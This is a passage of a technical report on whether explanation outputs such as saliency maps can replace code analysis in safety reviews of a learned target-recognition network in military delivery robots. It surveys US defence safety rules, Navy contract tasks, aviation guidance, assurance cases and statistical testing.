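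The sanity checks and hidden-cue experiments make the 80 per cent in this example plausible. A reviewer can avoid the mistake only if she knows how often the method produces a reassuring map for a faulty network, and a developer who submits fifty maps of one seeker has not given her that rate.

A wrong explanation can also cause mistakes after the decision it accompanied. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, in *Don't Be Fooled*, call this a misinformation effect and give the example of a student who uses an AI to revise architectural styles for an exam. The AI names every style correctly but gives wrong reasons. The student learns the reasons, becomes worse at telling the styles apart, and fails. In a weapon programme, reviewers who had wrongly concluded from maps that the seeker uses faces might ask for trials with many different faces but none with a borrowed coat. The manual might then warn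 soldiers about men who look like the recipient but not about men who dress like him.

### Procedures that help readers

The clearest evidence that people can learn to read explanations better comes from *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022), which DARPA helped to fund. The study adapted the after-action review for people who assess AI systems. The US Army invented this review, a guided discussion in which soldiers go over what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen and why.

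The 65 participants had played strategy games but had never taken an AI class. They watched a computer player lose a strategy game, which was paused twice so they could look for faults in a diagram of the moves the computer player had considered and the results it predicted. The diagrams contained ten known faults, such as a prediction of two new fighters from a building that could produce only one per round. Everyone saw the same diagrams after the same tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes. The comparison group had to write down only what the computer player had just done and could then search the diagram in any order. The review group also had to write why they thought it did that and what they would change, and they had to finish each row of the diagram before starting another.

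| Average per person | With the review procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real faults | 18% | 12% |

The procedure almost tripled the share of faults people found, and the review group did better on each of the ten faults. The tutorial can't explain the difference because both groups had it, and people with only the tutorial missed more than 90% of the faults. Khanna and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which part of the procedure helped. The extra questions may have made people think harder, or the rule about finishing each row may have kept them from skipping parts of the diagram.

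Even the review group missed three quarters of the faults, some of which the researchers had exaggerated to make them easier to see. A panel would have several reviewers, though. If five reviewers each had an independent 23 per cent chance of finding any given fault, together they would find $1 - 0.77^5$, or about 73 per cent. In practice they would find fewer, because reviewers usually miss the same faults. For comparison, Boehm and Basili put the average for code reviews at about 60 per cent.

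The diagram also had two advantages over most explanation outputs. It showed the computer player's actual search, so its faithfulness wasn't in doubt, and people could use the rules of the game to recognise impossible predictions. A saliency map makes no prediction that could break a rule. The procedure would therefore probably help the panel more with the mission planner's classifier, or with the named concepts in a concept bottleneck, than with saliency maps for the seeker.

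Stating a hypothesis first should also help. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) note that explanations have often revealed cues that someone already suspected. Users of the Carnegie Mellon tool also formed a suspicion and then tested it. Before seeing any maps, the panel could list the cues that worry it, such as the coat, the rain or the simulator's shading, and write down what kind of map would count against the seeker. This would make it harder to explain away an awkward map afterwards, but it would not help with cues missing from the list.

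Blinded controls would show how well the panel can tell sound networks from faulty ones. The developers would train extra networks, some sound and some with planted faults, and the reviewers would judge maps from these and the real seeker without knowing which network produced each map. If they rejected seven of ten faulty networks but also six of ten sound ones, their verdict on the seeker would be very weak evidence. Researchers already use this design to study people who read explanations, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their quality testers, but no one has tested whether it improves the judgement of a real review panel. It would also require several more training runs.

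A cheaper option is to test reviewers on material with known answers. Siu, Leahy and Mann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory did this in *STL* (2023), because engineers often assume that people can easily check a robot's behaviour against formal specifications, which are exact rules in a logical notation. Participants, including some from research groups that specialise in such notation, read specifications for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid and judged whether its plans were valid. The specifications contained 17 to 49 symbols and appeared as raw formulas or in other forms, such as decision trees. Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best scorer earned a further $25.

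Siu and colleagues measured confidence as well as accuracy, and a safety panel should do the same for its members' readings of explanation outputs. Before the review, each member could judge twenty maps or extracted rules from networks whose faults the organisers know, and rate her confidence in each answer. If members were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, the board should not treat their confidence in the seeker as evidence that it is safe.

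## How safety authorities have treated explanations

No public US weapon safety rule appears to let a programme submit explanation outputs in place of code analysis. Some rules do require people to understand a weapon's software, and the Navy has paid researchers to work out what reviewers should do when they can't read it. These documents differ in force. A directive binds the whole Department of Defense, a military standard binds a supplier when a contract cites it, and a memo or guide sets expectations. Commissioned research binds nobody, though it may show what a safety office is considering.

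### What the binding rules require

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), comes closer than any other US rule to making explainability a condition of approval. It requires designers to use technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can see into, audit and explain, and to give operators controls they can readily understand. It also requires rigorous verification and realistic testing, even for programmes that meet these requirements.

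Under this wording, people have to do the explaining. A supplier whose engineers could describe the seeker's training data, its known failures and the reasons for its design might comply without producing saliency maps, and producing many of them might not be enough if nobody could say where the training pictures came from.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and no new text seems to have become public since.

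The memorandum's stated aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter how the department would limit the risks if the update shortened testing and verification. Shorter testing would also make explanations more tempting as evidence, because a developer can produce many explanation maps in less time than it takes to arrange one field trial.

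The requirement for code analysis comes from MIL-STD-882E, and the 2023 amendment did not change it. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists the changes that were made, none of which concerns AI. Their purpose was to bring civilian harm into the standard, which now defines the term and gives measures against such harm as an example of the requirements that a programme must identify, write into its specifications and pass on to subcontractors. The Pentagon plan behind the amendment gave examples of suitable features, such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. For the delivery robots, the amendment strengthens the case for a written requirement to protect bystanders.

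A larger revision has moved slowly. Since 2021, a joint working group has been considering whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one from outside government. Hales reports that the group identified 31 outside standards, evaluated the only one that looked viable and rejected it in December 2022, partly because it gave too little guidance on analysing hazards that involve hardware, software and people. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a technical team then found 62 gaps in the current standard, but do not list them. The Pentagon's AI office is one of the specialist groups attached to the effort, so some of the gaps may well concern learned components.

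The next edition, MIL-STD-882F, will appear only if the working group recommends it and the Defense Standardization Council approves it. As of June 2026, it had not replaced the 2023 amendment in GlobalSpec's catalogue. A programme that wants to submit explanations for a function at index 1 must therefore still either persuade the buyer to approve a substitute task or seek formal acceptance of a high risk.

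The department has been stricter about code that AI tools write. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction in force since 8 September 2026. Developers must treat such code as unverified and give it the same review as human-written code, or a similarly rigorous one. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Reviewers would therefore still read the interlock if a language model wrote it, but they cannot usefully read the seeker's weights.

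The instruction also requires projects to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, so that others can assess the risks and trace the AI-driven parts. A panel could check a similar record for the seeker against files and dates, which it cannot do with a saliency map, but the record would not show what the network had learned.

The Pentagon's general principles for AI, six "Responsible AI" tenets set out in a 2021 memo, have less force. They cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets,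 and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were still at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets are "not a department instruction". A new tenet about explanations would have the same weakness.

### The Navy's fourteen tasks

The most detailed US proposal for replacing code-level tasks came out of the delivery robot project. *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) describes two years of work that the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity funded. (A CDRL lists the documents a supplier must deliver under a contract.) The team built a mock-up of the robots' planning software and used it to work out which checks would give reviewers confidence in a learned component. They arrived at fourteen tasks over five stages: requirements, architecture,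 algorithm design, algorithm coding, and test and evaluation. Nagy recommends that buyers write these tasks into contracts through an "AI development plan", but the tasks are not Navy policy.

Nagy sees training data, rather than the difficulty of reading a network, as the main problem. He calls it the "Achilles heel" because no official guidance specifies how much data a buyer needs or how good it must be. He thinks teaching buyers how an algorithm works, without the detailed mathematics, can stop AI from looking like a "magical black box" to them. He is probably right that bad data causes more failures than ignorance of the algorithm. But even a buyer who fully understood convolutional networks would not know whether a particular network recognises a person by his coat.

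Nagy's slides for the same talk assign the tasks to five levels. Only level 1 includes the coding stage, where reviewers of ordinary software would analyse the code. The slides recommend six tasks for that stage:

| Task | What the programme does |
|---|---|
| 5. Training set alignment test | Ranks the attributes of each class by importance, as a baseline for judging the training set |
| 6. Sources and attributes | Groups the ranked attributes by importance and by whether the data will be available on a mission |
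| 7. Data set generation | Discusses the quality, quantity and realism of the training data |
| 11. ROC or precision-recall analysis | Measures how well the scores separate one class from another |
| 13. Subsystem hazard analysis | Records the hazards in a set format |
| 14. Algorithm development | Discusses best practice in developing the algorithm |

Three of these six tasks concern the training data, one concerns performance, and the other two concern hazards and development practice. None of the six is an explanation technique, nor are any of the other eight tasks. As with the draft tasks of 2021, reviewers would learn from them how the developers built the seeker and how often it was right, but not what rules it follows.

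Task 5 looks most like an explanation because it ranks attributes by importance, as feature attributions do, but people write this ranking as a requirement before training. For the seeker, specialists might put the jaw first, the nose second and the coat last. The developers would check whether the training pictures show the jaw and nose clearly enough. The network could still learn to use the coat if every picture of the recipient also showed it.

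A reviewer could compare the specialists' ranking with one from SHAP or Integrated Gradients. For the mission planner, which has 17 named inputs, the comparison could reveal a disagreement worth investigating. It would be less reliable for the seeker, because these methods performed poorly on images in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests.

Task 9 offers a better check. It includes a table comparing the success rates the developers expect for combinations of attributes from different priority groups with the actual results. Suppose the developers expect the seeker to recognise the recipient in 95 per cent of pictures that show his face but not his coat, and in almost none that show only the coat. If it succeeds in 40 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second, the panel has found the fault without an explanation, although this requires someone to have included the coat among the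 attributes.

The performance tasks would be less likely to expose it. Task 10 calls for a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gave each answer for each kind of picture. An invented one for the seeker might look like this:

| | Seeker answers "recipient" | Seeker answers "someone else" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pictures of the recipient | 980 | 20 |
| 9,000 pictures of bystanders | 9 | 8,991 |

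The seeker is right 99.7 per cent of the time. The table separates the nine dangerous errors from the 20 that would only delay a delivery, but it does not show what the bystanders in those nine errors had in common.

Task 11 can use the area under the ROC curve, a single number for how well the scores separate two groups. Ignoring ties, it is the probability that a random picture of the recipient, $x_r$, gets a higher score than a random picture of a bystander, $x_b$:

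$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(S(x_r) > S(x_b)\big)$$

If the recipient wears his coat in every test picture and no bystander has one like it, a network that relies only on the coat can reach the maximum of 1.

Task 8 makes this more likely. It requires developers to set aside a random sample of the curated training data for testing before anyone uses the data. This is good practice because it keeps them from training on the test data, but the sample will have the same coats and simulator quirks as the rest of the collection.

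### A person instead of a code check

In *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, Nagy and Miller (2021) repeat the robot project's main advice that designers should involve a person and make a learned function less critical, because checking the code of such a function is "impractical". They mention explanations only indirectly, in a list of 31 possible root causes of AI failure taken from earlier work. The list puts "lack of explainability" under operator trust, with lack of confidence and overreliance, rather than under problems with training data, validation or algorithms.

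The method breaks a mission into tasks and rates how well the robot and the person can each perform or support them. For each task, the analyst considers whether the person can observe the robot, predict what it will do next and direct it. In the delivery scenario, a screen shows the user each robot's state and planned route. The user can take manual control, cancel a delivery, abort the operation, verify the recipient visually, raise the score the seeker requires to accept someone, or switch from the learned recognition function to a conventional one. None of these actions requires an explanation from the seeker. Looking at the recipient's face lets the user check the seeker's answer, which is better protection than checking the reasons for it.

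Nagy and Miller go too far, however, when they suggest that human involvement by itself removes the code check. Under MIL-STD-882E, the kind of involvement matters:

| Arrangement | Control category | Index if the hazard is catastrophic | Code analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers alone | 1 | 1 | Required |
| The user can watch and has time to abort | 2 | 1 | Required |
| The user must approve each handover, and there are other independent safeguards | 3 | 2 | Not required |

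An abort button therefore isn't enough. The robot must be unable to hand over the package until someone approves.

Suppose the developers add a saliency map to the user's screen to help him decide whether to abort. If he has to act on it immediately to prevent a catastrophe, the software that draws the map falls into category 2, and the standard requires analysis of its code too. The map would also make his check less independent, because he would be judging the seeker partly on information derived from the seeker.

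### Advice from the Naval Postgraduate School

Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, are more sceptical about human checks. They wrote the report at the Naval Postgraduate School for the Navy's air warfare centre, and it does not represent official policy. They point out that people who supervise automated systems often fail to catch errors because they rely too heavily on the automation, misunderstand what mode it is in, tire of alarms or lose their skills through lack of practice. Explanations can help with some of these problems, but Kroll and Berzins think research on explanations often focuses too narrowly on the model's inner workings.

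Kroll and Berzins distinguish two uses for explanations. An operator might use one to decide when to overrule a system, but then all the problems of human supervision apply. Developers might use one as a debugging tool to find out why something failed. Kroll and Berzins think this second need is better described as traceability, which includes the decisions of people and organisations that shaped the system as well as the calculation behind one answer. If the seeker approached a stranger, investigators would want to know who chose the training pictures, why almost none showed the recipient without his coat, and who approved the test results. A saliency map might lead them to ask those questions, but they would have to find the answers in the development records.

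A study of pneumonia patients shows how a readable model can help a reviewer. Researchers built several models to help doctors decide which patients to admit. A neural network was the most accurate. A rule-based model, trained for the same purpose, had learned that patients with asthma were at low risk, which is medically wrong and could have led doctors to send vulnerable people home. Asthma patients had done well because the hospitals had a policy of admitting them immediately, and some put them straight into critical care. The data did not record this difference in treatment.

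More test data from the same hospitals would probably have confirmed the rule, because asthma patients there did have better outcomes. Someone had to read the rule and know enough medicine to object. This is the best argument for including something readable in a safety review, because reading the rule exposed a dangerous fault that would have raised the model's score on ordinary accuracy tests. However, the evidence came from a readable model, not from a post-hoc explanation of the neural network, and the rule was simple enough for doctors to check against what they knew.

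An engineer cannot tell whether a model matches reality just by reading it. Kroll and Berzins make a similar point about expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from a store of facts and rules. An engineer can trace a decision through the branches of a tree without learning why those branches are there, and she needs outside knowledge to judge whether they are right. The same would apply to rules that a tool extracted from the seeker.

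Kroll and Berzins discuss formal verification, instead of explanations, as a way to establish facts about whole classes of input. An analyst writes a claim about the network, and a program called a solver tries to prove it for every possible input or find an exception. Researchers have used this method to verify properties of a network for avoiding aircraft collisions. That network is small by modern standards, and complete proofs become impractical as networks grow.

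The seeker presents another difficulty, because nobody can define "a bystander" as a condition on pixels. The panel could ask for a proof that changing every pixel's brightness by up to 1 per cent never changes the answer for a given picture, but not for a proof that the robot never approaches a bystander. Approximate methods can handle larger networks, but Kroll and Berzins recommend more research on military uses before safety guidelines include these methods.

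They recommend designing the whole system to tolerate a failure of its AI, with a way to detect the failure and a backup to take over. Reviewers should then examine the evidence that the detection and backup work, without relying on explanations or proofs. If people do the checking, reviewers should assess their training, their screens and the rate of false alarms. They write that problems with human understanding of a system's actions are "rarely issues of explainability or inscrutability" and more often concern how the system fits into people's work.

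For the robots, the backup might be a radio tag that the recipient carries. Suppose the seeker and the tag reader each wrongly accept one bystander in 100. If their errors are independent, both will accept the same bystander only once in 10,000. A second image network trained on the same synthetic pictures might provide almost no extra protection, because both networks could have learned to rely on the coat. Reviewers can test for such shared errors by giving both checks the same difficult cases.

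Kroll and Berzins think explanation techniques show promise for making AI more reliable and for the hardest part of the problem, which is checking whether a model matches the real world. This supports using explanations during development and investigation, but not replacing a code-level task with them.

### Civil aviation and British defence

Military airworthiness authorities draw on civil aviation standards, and civil regulators have treated explanations more formally. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two kinds of explainability in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Operational explainability gives crews and other users information they can understand in time to act on it. Development and post-operations explainability is for the engineers, certifiers and accident investigators who examine a system before or after its use.

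The second kind is close to what the robots' safety panel would need. But EASA treats it as an addition to learning assurance, which is evidence that the developers managed the data and training properly and that the network performs well on new inputs. The concept paper also has a separate part on reducing the remaining risk when nobody can explain the network's inner workings well enough. An applicant who supplied excellent explanations would still need to meet the other requirements.

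The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, so robots that chose a recipient and delivered a hazardous package on their own would fall outside its scope. It is also non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI, a step towards rules that applicants could use to show compliance. The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, on how to develop and approve aviation products that contain machine learning.

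The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 ethical principles for AI also require the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs, and require designers to build in the means for it. JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI, puts those principles into practice across British defence. An operator might gain an appropriate understanding from training, clear limits on use and a well-designed screen, but none of these would let a reviewer draw the conclusions she could draw from readable code.

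### Statistical guarantees and the faults they miss

Hardly any of the regulators who require explainability or the engineers who doubt its value propose explanations as a complete replacement for other evidence. They disagree about how much explanations add. Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, argues that explanations cannot restore the assurance that code analysis provides. It would benefit from approval rules that did not depend on explanations, so its argument needs independent support. The experiments with planted cues provide some, because the explanations often failed to distinguish sound networks from faulty ones.

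The main alternative is a statistical guarantee. Suppose reviewers test a finished network on $n$ independent pictures that the developers have never used, and it gets a share $\hat{e}$ of them wrong. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how much higher the true error rate $e$ is likely to be. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$e \le \hat{e} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

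For 10,000 pictures and 95 per cent confidence, the last term is about 0.012. If the seeker got 0.3 per cent of the pictures wrong, its true error rate would be at most about 1.5 per cent. Sharper formulas give a lower limit when errors are rare. No saliency map supports a limit like this, and reviewers can calculate it without looking inside the network.

But the guarantee, like any test result, applies only to pictures like those in the test set. The pneumonia data had this problem, so a model could have predicted outcomes accurately for new patients at the same hospitals and still been dangerous once doctors used it to decide whom to admit.

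Explanations can help reviewers question whether the test pictures resemble what the robots will encounter. But as with the Carnegie Mellon tool, explanations only help reviewers choose what to test, and the evidence comes from running the network.

### Decisions by the boards

No published decision by a US weapon safety board seems to have depended on an explanation output. This is weak evidence about what the boards do, because they give their findings to the programmes they review, and much of the information about a weapon is too sensitive to publish. A board may have accepted or rejected a set of saliency maps without anyone outside the programme hearing of it.

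The services' weapon safety specialists can compare cases more easily than outsiders can, because they meet to discuss shared problems in a Joint Weapon Safety Working Group, which the Department of Defense describes on its system safety page. If a board has received explanation outputs, the group may know. Suppliers without access to those discussions have no public precedent to consult, and neither do the researchers who develop explanation methods.

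Medicine offers a public example of a regulator approving a learned component. Kroll and Berzins report that the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a neural network that screens patients for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The network can be used without a clinician's direct judgement, but a positive result leads only to a referral to an expert, who makes the diagnosis. Kroll and Berzins do not suggest that explanations played any part in the decision. The referral helps limit the harm from false alarms, but a patient whose disease the network misses may not see the expert. The delivery robots have no such check unless someone confirms the recipient before the handover.

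## What explanations can support in a safety submission

There is no public board decision to cite, so a programme that wants to submit explanation outputs for the delivery robots' seeker has to argue for them on their merits. Its best argument is that explanations have exposed faults in models that did well in accuracy tests.

### Faults that explanations exposed

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers trained on a long-used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) One classifier was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both recognised horses well. The researchers made saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's score back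 through its layers and divides it among the pixels. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older model's maps highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

The researchers then edited the tag out of a horse photograph, and the older model no longer classified it as a horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the model's output changed from car to horse. Anyone with the model could repeat these edits, so nobody needed to trust the maps.

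A radar case is closer to a weapon. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, studied eight networks that identify ten kinds of target in radar images. The standard images date from the 1990s and show the targets on flat grassland, but the ground looks slightly different for each kind. Li and colleagues, who work at China's National University of Defense Technology, divided each image into the target, its radar shadow and the background, and calculated each region's Shapley value. With only three regions, an exact calculation takes just eight runs of the network. These are the results for four of the networks:

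| Network | Test accuracy (%) | Target's share (%) | Shadow's share (%) | Background's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 97.2 | 53.2 | 19.7 | 27.1 |
| A-ConvNet | 95.7 | 44.5 | 19.6 | 35.9 |
| ResNet50 | 98.0 | 36.5 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 98.2 | 27.4 | 23.0 | 49.7 |

The most accurate of the eight networks got half its score from the ground around the target. In A-ConvNet, the target itself lowered the correct answer's score for four of the ten kinds of target. When Li and colleagues evened out the brightness of the ground relative to the targets, the ground's share of the score fell, but large networks still relied on its texture.

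They measured that fall with Shapley values again, so it is weaker confirmation than the edited horse photographs. In a stronger test, earlier researchers gave networks pieces of background with no target in them, and the networks still predicted the right target more often than chance. An ordinary test had already revealed the fault, and the explanations showed how large it was.

Developers can also inherit such faults. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that they are widespread in models trained without labels, which many other systems use as a starting point. According to Nagy and colleagues, the robots' developers were considering a similar approach, transfer learning, which adapts a network trained for one task to another. If the original network had a hidden fault, the seeker could have it too, and the developers might find no sign of its cause in their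 own training pictures.

### What three hundred clean maps are worth

In the horse case, a map pointed to a fault, and a test using a few edited pictures confirmed it. The same test would have exposed a false alarm. When a map looks fine, reviewers have no particular fault to test for, so nothing corrects the map if it is wrong.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had this problem too when they looked through maps for all 20 classes of object. They missed a different fault in the neural network that had ignored the source tag. The network accepts only square pictures, so a program fills in the edges of the others. For aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat this filling as a sign of an aeroplane.

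They found this only by using the program SpRAy, which shrinks the maps to a common size, links each map to those most like it and looks for clusters. The aeroplane maps fell into distinct clusters, and one cluster led the researchers to the filled-in edges. When they filled the edges differently, the network's answers changed considerably.

A safety panel should ask for this kind of sorting, because a program can cover every picture in a test set, while people tire after a few hundred maps. But someone still has to recognise that a cluster is odd. If the seeker used the recipient's coat in every picture, there might be only one cluster, and nothing would stand out.

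Suppose the developers choose 300 test pictures at random and make a map of each, and the reviewers see nothing wrong with any of them. If a share $p$ of all such maps had a visible fault, the chance of choosing 300 without one would be $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{300} = 0.01$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three: after $n$ trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$, with 95 per cent confidence. The panel can conclude that fewer than about 1 in 100 maps have a fault its reviewers would notice, but this limit doesn't cover faults they would miss. If they notice only one faulty map in five, up to 5 per cent of the maps could be faulty. If they notice none, as could happen with a cue like the blurred background in the hidden-cue experiments, the seeker could be using that cue in every picture.

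By contrast, if the robot could have approached the wrong person in each of 3,000 independent trials and never did, the same formula gives a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 under those conditions. This is a limit on the rate of the event the board wants to prevent. Making 3,000 maps instead of 300 would tighten the limit on visible faults, but reviewers would still miss the same kinds of fault.

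### Explanations in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that uses evidence to support a claim, for example that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and the evidence at the bottom.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build a safety case for a learned component in six stages, from defining the scope to deploying the component. Engineers first turn each safety requirement into something they can measure. For a self-driving car that must locate pedestrians correctly, they might require that the box the network draws around a pedestrian be no more than 10 per cent too large in any dimension. They then check the finished model against each requirement by testing, formal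 verification or both, using data the developers have not seen.

AMLAS lets engineers add other kinds of evidence if they justify the addition, so a programme could try to include explanations. The guidance discusses explanations in a note on interpretability, where experts may have to judge whether they can understand the explanations. Such an explanation is evidence that people can understand the seeker's decisions, but engineers still need tests or proofs to support the claim that the seeker avoids bystanders.

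*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable argument that a model is "sufficiently interpretable in the intended context". The developer must show that the explanations give the right kind of information, are faithful to the model, reach the right people at the right time and in the right setting, and come in a format those people can understand. In the paper's example, one network turns an eye scan into a map of the tissues and a second turns the map into a diagnosis. Doctors can follow this sequence because it resembles how they make a diagnosis, although nobody has interpreted either network.

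Saliency maps of the seeker would have difficulty meeting the first of these conditions. Ward and Habli distinguish explanations of a whole model, which support reasoning about all its future decisions, from explanations of single decisions. The panel needs explanations of the whole model, but saliency maps explain single decisions. Even a programme that met every condition would have shown only that people can understand the seeker. It would not have shown that the seeker is safe, because the behaviour they understand could itself be a fault, such as recognising coats.

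Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, worked through a fuller example, a neural network that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator. The network's area under the ROC curve was 0.92, against 0.83 for logistic regression, a readable model. Readable models therefore do not always perform as well as less readable ones on tables of named features.

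They used explanations for three claims:

- **The training data suited the task.** They suspected that patients who had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours were misleading the network. For one test patient, an influence ranking put three such cases among the 15 most harmful training examples, and they left this group out.
- **The network relied on medically sensible features.** Sedation and oxygen levels ranked high, while age, gender and ethnicity had little influence. Doctors could judge this ranking because every feature had a name.
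- **Small changes would not flip its answer.** For one patient, the counterfactual examples changed at least five of the 25 features.

The second claim is the most useful for a safety review. However, the rankings were averages over the whole data set, so they could hide a group of patients for whom the network relied on something else. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the third claim would need data from many more patients. Explanations of the robots' mission planner, which has 17 named inputs, could support similar claims.

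A separate branch of their argument uses traceability, test coverage and static analysis (examining code without running it) to show that the software is correctly built. Code inspection belongs in this branch, where they see no role for explanations. They conclude that explanations are valuable but cannot assure safety alone.

The US Navy has shown interest in this kind of argument. *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems* (Lange, Coronado and colleagues, 2024), a slide deck from one of its research centres, combines AMLAS with level of rigor to help commanders decide whether an argument still holds where they want to use a system. One slide leaves open whether weak rigor undermines the argument, but it surely does when a claim rests on an unfinished task.

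### A claim about the coat

Explanations are most useful in an assurance case for justifying the choice of tests. Suppose the robots' programme makes this claim:

> In dry weather and daylight, the seeker accepts fewer than 1 in 1,000 bystanders who are wearing the recipient's coat.

The argument for it might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The seeker rejects bystanders in the coat | 3,000 trials with different bystanders and no acceptances | An acceptance, or trials that reuse a few people or video clips |
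| The trials resemble real deliveries | Real camera pictures from the planned kinds of street | Pictures from the simulator that produced the training data |
| The coat is one of the cues most worth testing | Saliency maps, counterfactual pairs and the panel's own list of suspicions | Maps that look the same for a scrambled network, or a field failure caused by a cue nobody listed |
| The robots will carry the network that was tested | A digital fingerprint of the weights file | Retraining after the trials |

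One acceptance in 3,000 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the claim would fail. The developers would have to fix the number of trials in advance, because continuing until the figure looked better would invalidate the 95 per cent confidence level.

If the maps turned out to be worthless, the panel would be less sure that it had tested the right cues, but the result for the coat would still hold. Imagining a submission without its maps is a good way to check whether a programme relies too heavily on explanations. If its main claim would then be unsupported, the programme is using the maps in place of tests that nobody has done.

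### What can carry the weight of code inspection

Formal verification comes closest to code inspection because it can prove a statement about every input in a range. The one-input network from the discussion of gradients is small enough to verify by hand:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

A solver can prove that the output is at least 0.6 for every $x$ from 0.6 to 3 by checking two cases, which together cover the infinitely many inputs in that range. It splits the range at 1, where the network's only unit switches off. From 0.6 to 1, the output equals $x$, so it is at least 0.6. Above 1, the output is always 1.

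The best-known real example is a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of its networks has 300 units and takes five numbers as input, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft. A proof could involve $2^{300}$ cases, but solvers can rule out huge numbers of them at once. Hawkins and colleagues describe how researchers proved that the input regions in which the system issues an alert contain no inconsistent alerts. Another team's tool identified regions in which the system always advises a weak left turn.

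Accounts differ on how far these methods scale. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes formal verifiers as too slow for real aerospace models and limited to small, simple networks. Jia and colleagues cite a survey that includes tools for networks with millions of units. Both may be right, since some properties are much easier to prove than others. The tools of 2025 and 2026 can probably handle larger networks than either account describes.

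Even if a tool could handle the seeker, the developers would still have to define a bystander in pixels. Hawkins and colleagues add that a proof about small changes in pixel values is little evidence of how a network will perform in rain. If the developers replaced the mission planner's classifier with a small network, that network would be a much better candidate for such a tool because its inputs are named.

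Durand and colleagues prefer statistical testing and call a deeper understanding of a network's layers "unnecessary for the certification argument". Two of them worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous aircraft. In their illustrative hazard table, a catastrophic failure may occur no more than once in a billion landing approaches. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take about three billion approaches without a failure. The learned function in the table detects the runway. Its failure is less severe and has a limit of 1 in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure to show.

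To reduce the number of tests, testers use a simulator and a program that concentrates on conditions where failure is likely, then corrects the estimate for that focus. The estimate can be no better than the simulator. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, also warns that testing has limited value when nobody has fully specified what a system should do.

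Runtime monitors check a system while it is in use and intervene when something looks wrong. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car hands control to its driver when the light falls below the level engineers approved for its pedestrian detector. The robots could stop in heavy rain, or when the camera's pictures differ too much from the training data. But a stranger wearing the recipient's coat on a dry, bright day would trigger neither monitor.

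The robots could also compare several video frames before deciding, but consecutive frames show the same coat, so the seeker would probably make the same mistake in all of them. If its errors were independent, a seeker that was right in 80 per cent of frames would be right about 94 per cent of the time when it took the majority of five.

Conventional safeguards can lower the seeker's control category to 3, the goal Nagy and colleagues recommend, so that its code no longer needs analysis. For example, an interlock could open the gripper only if a radio tag carried by the recipient is within two metres and the user has approved the handover. Reviewers could inspect the interlock in full because it would be a few lines of ordinary code.

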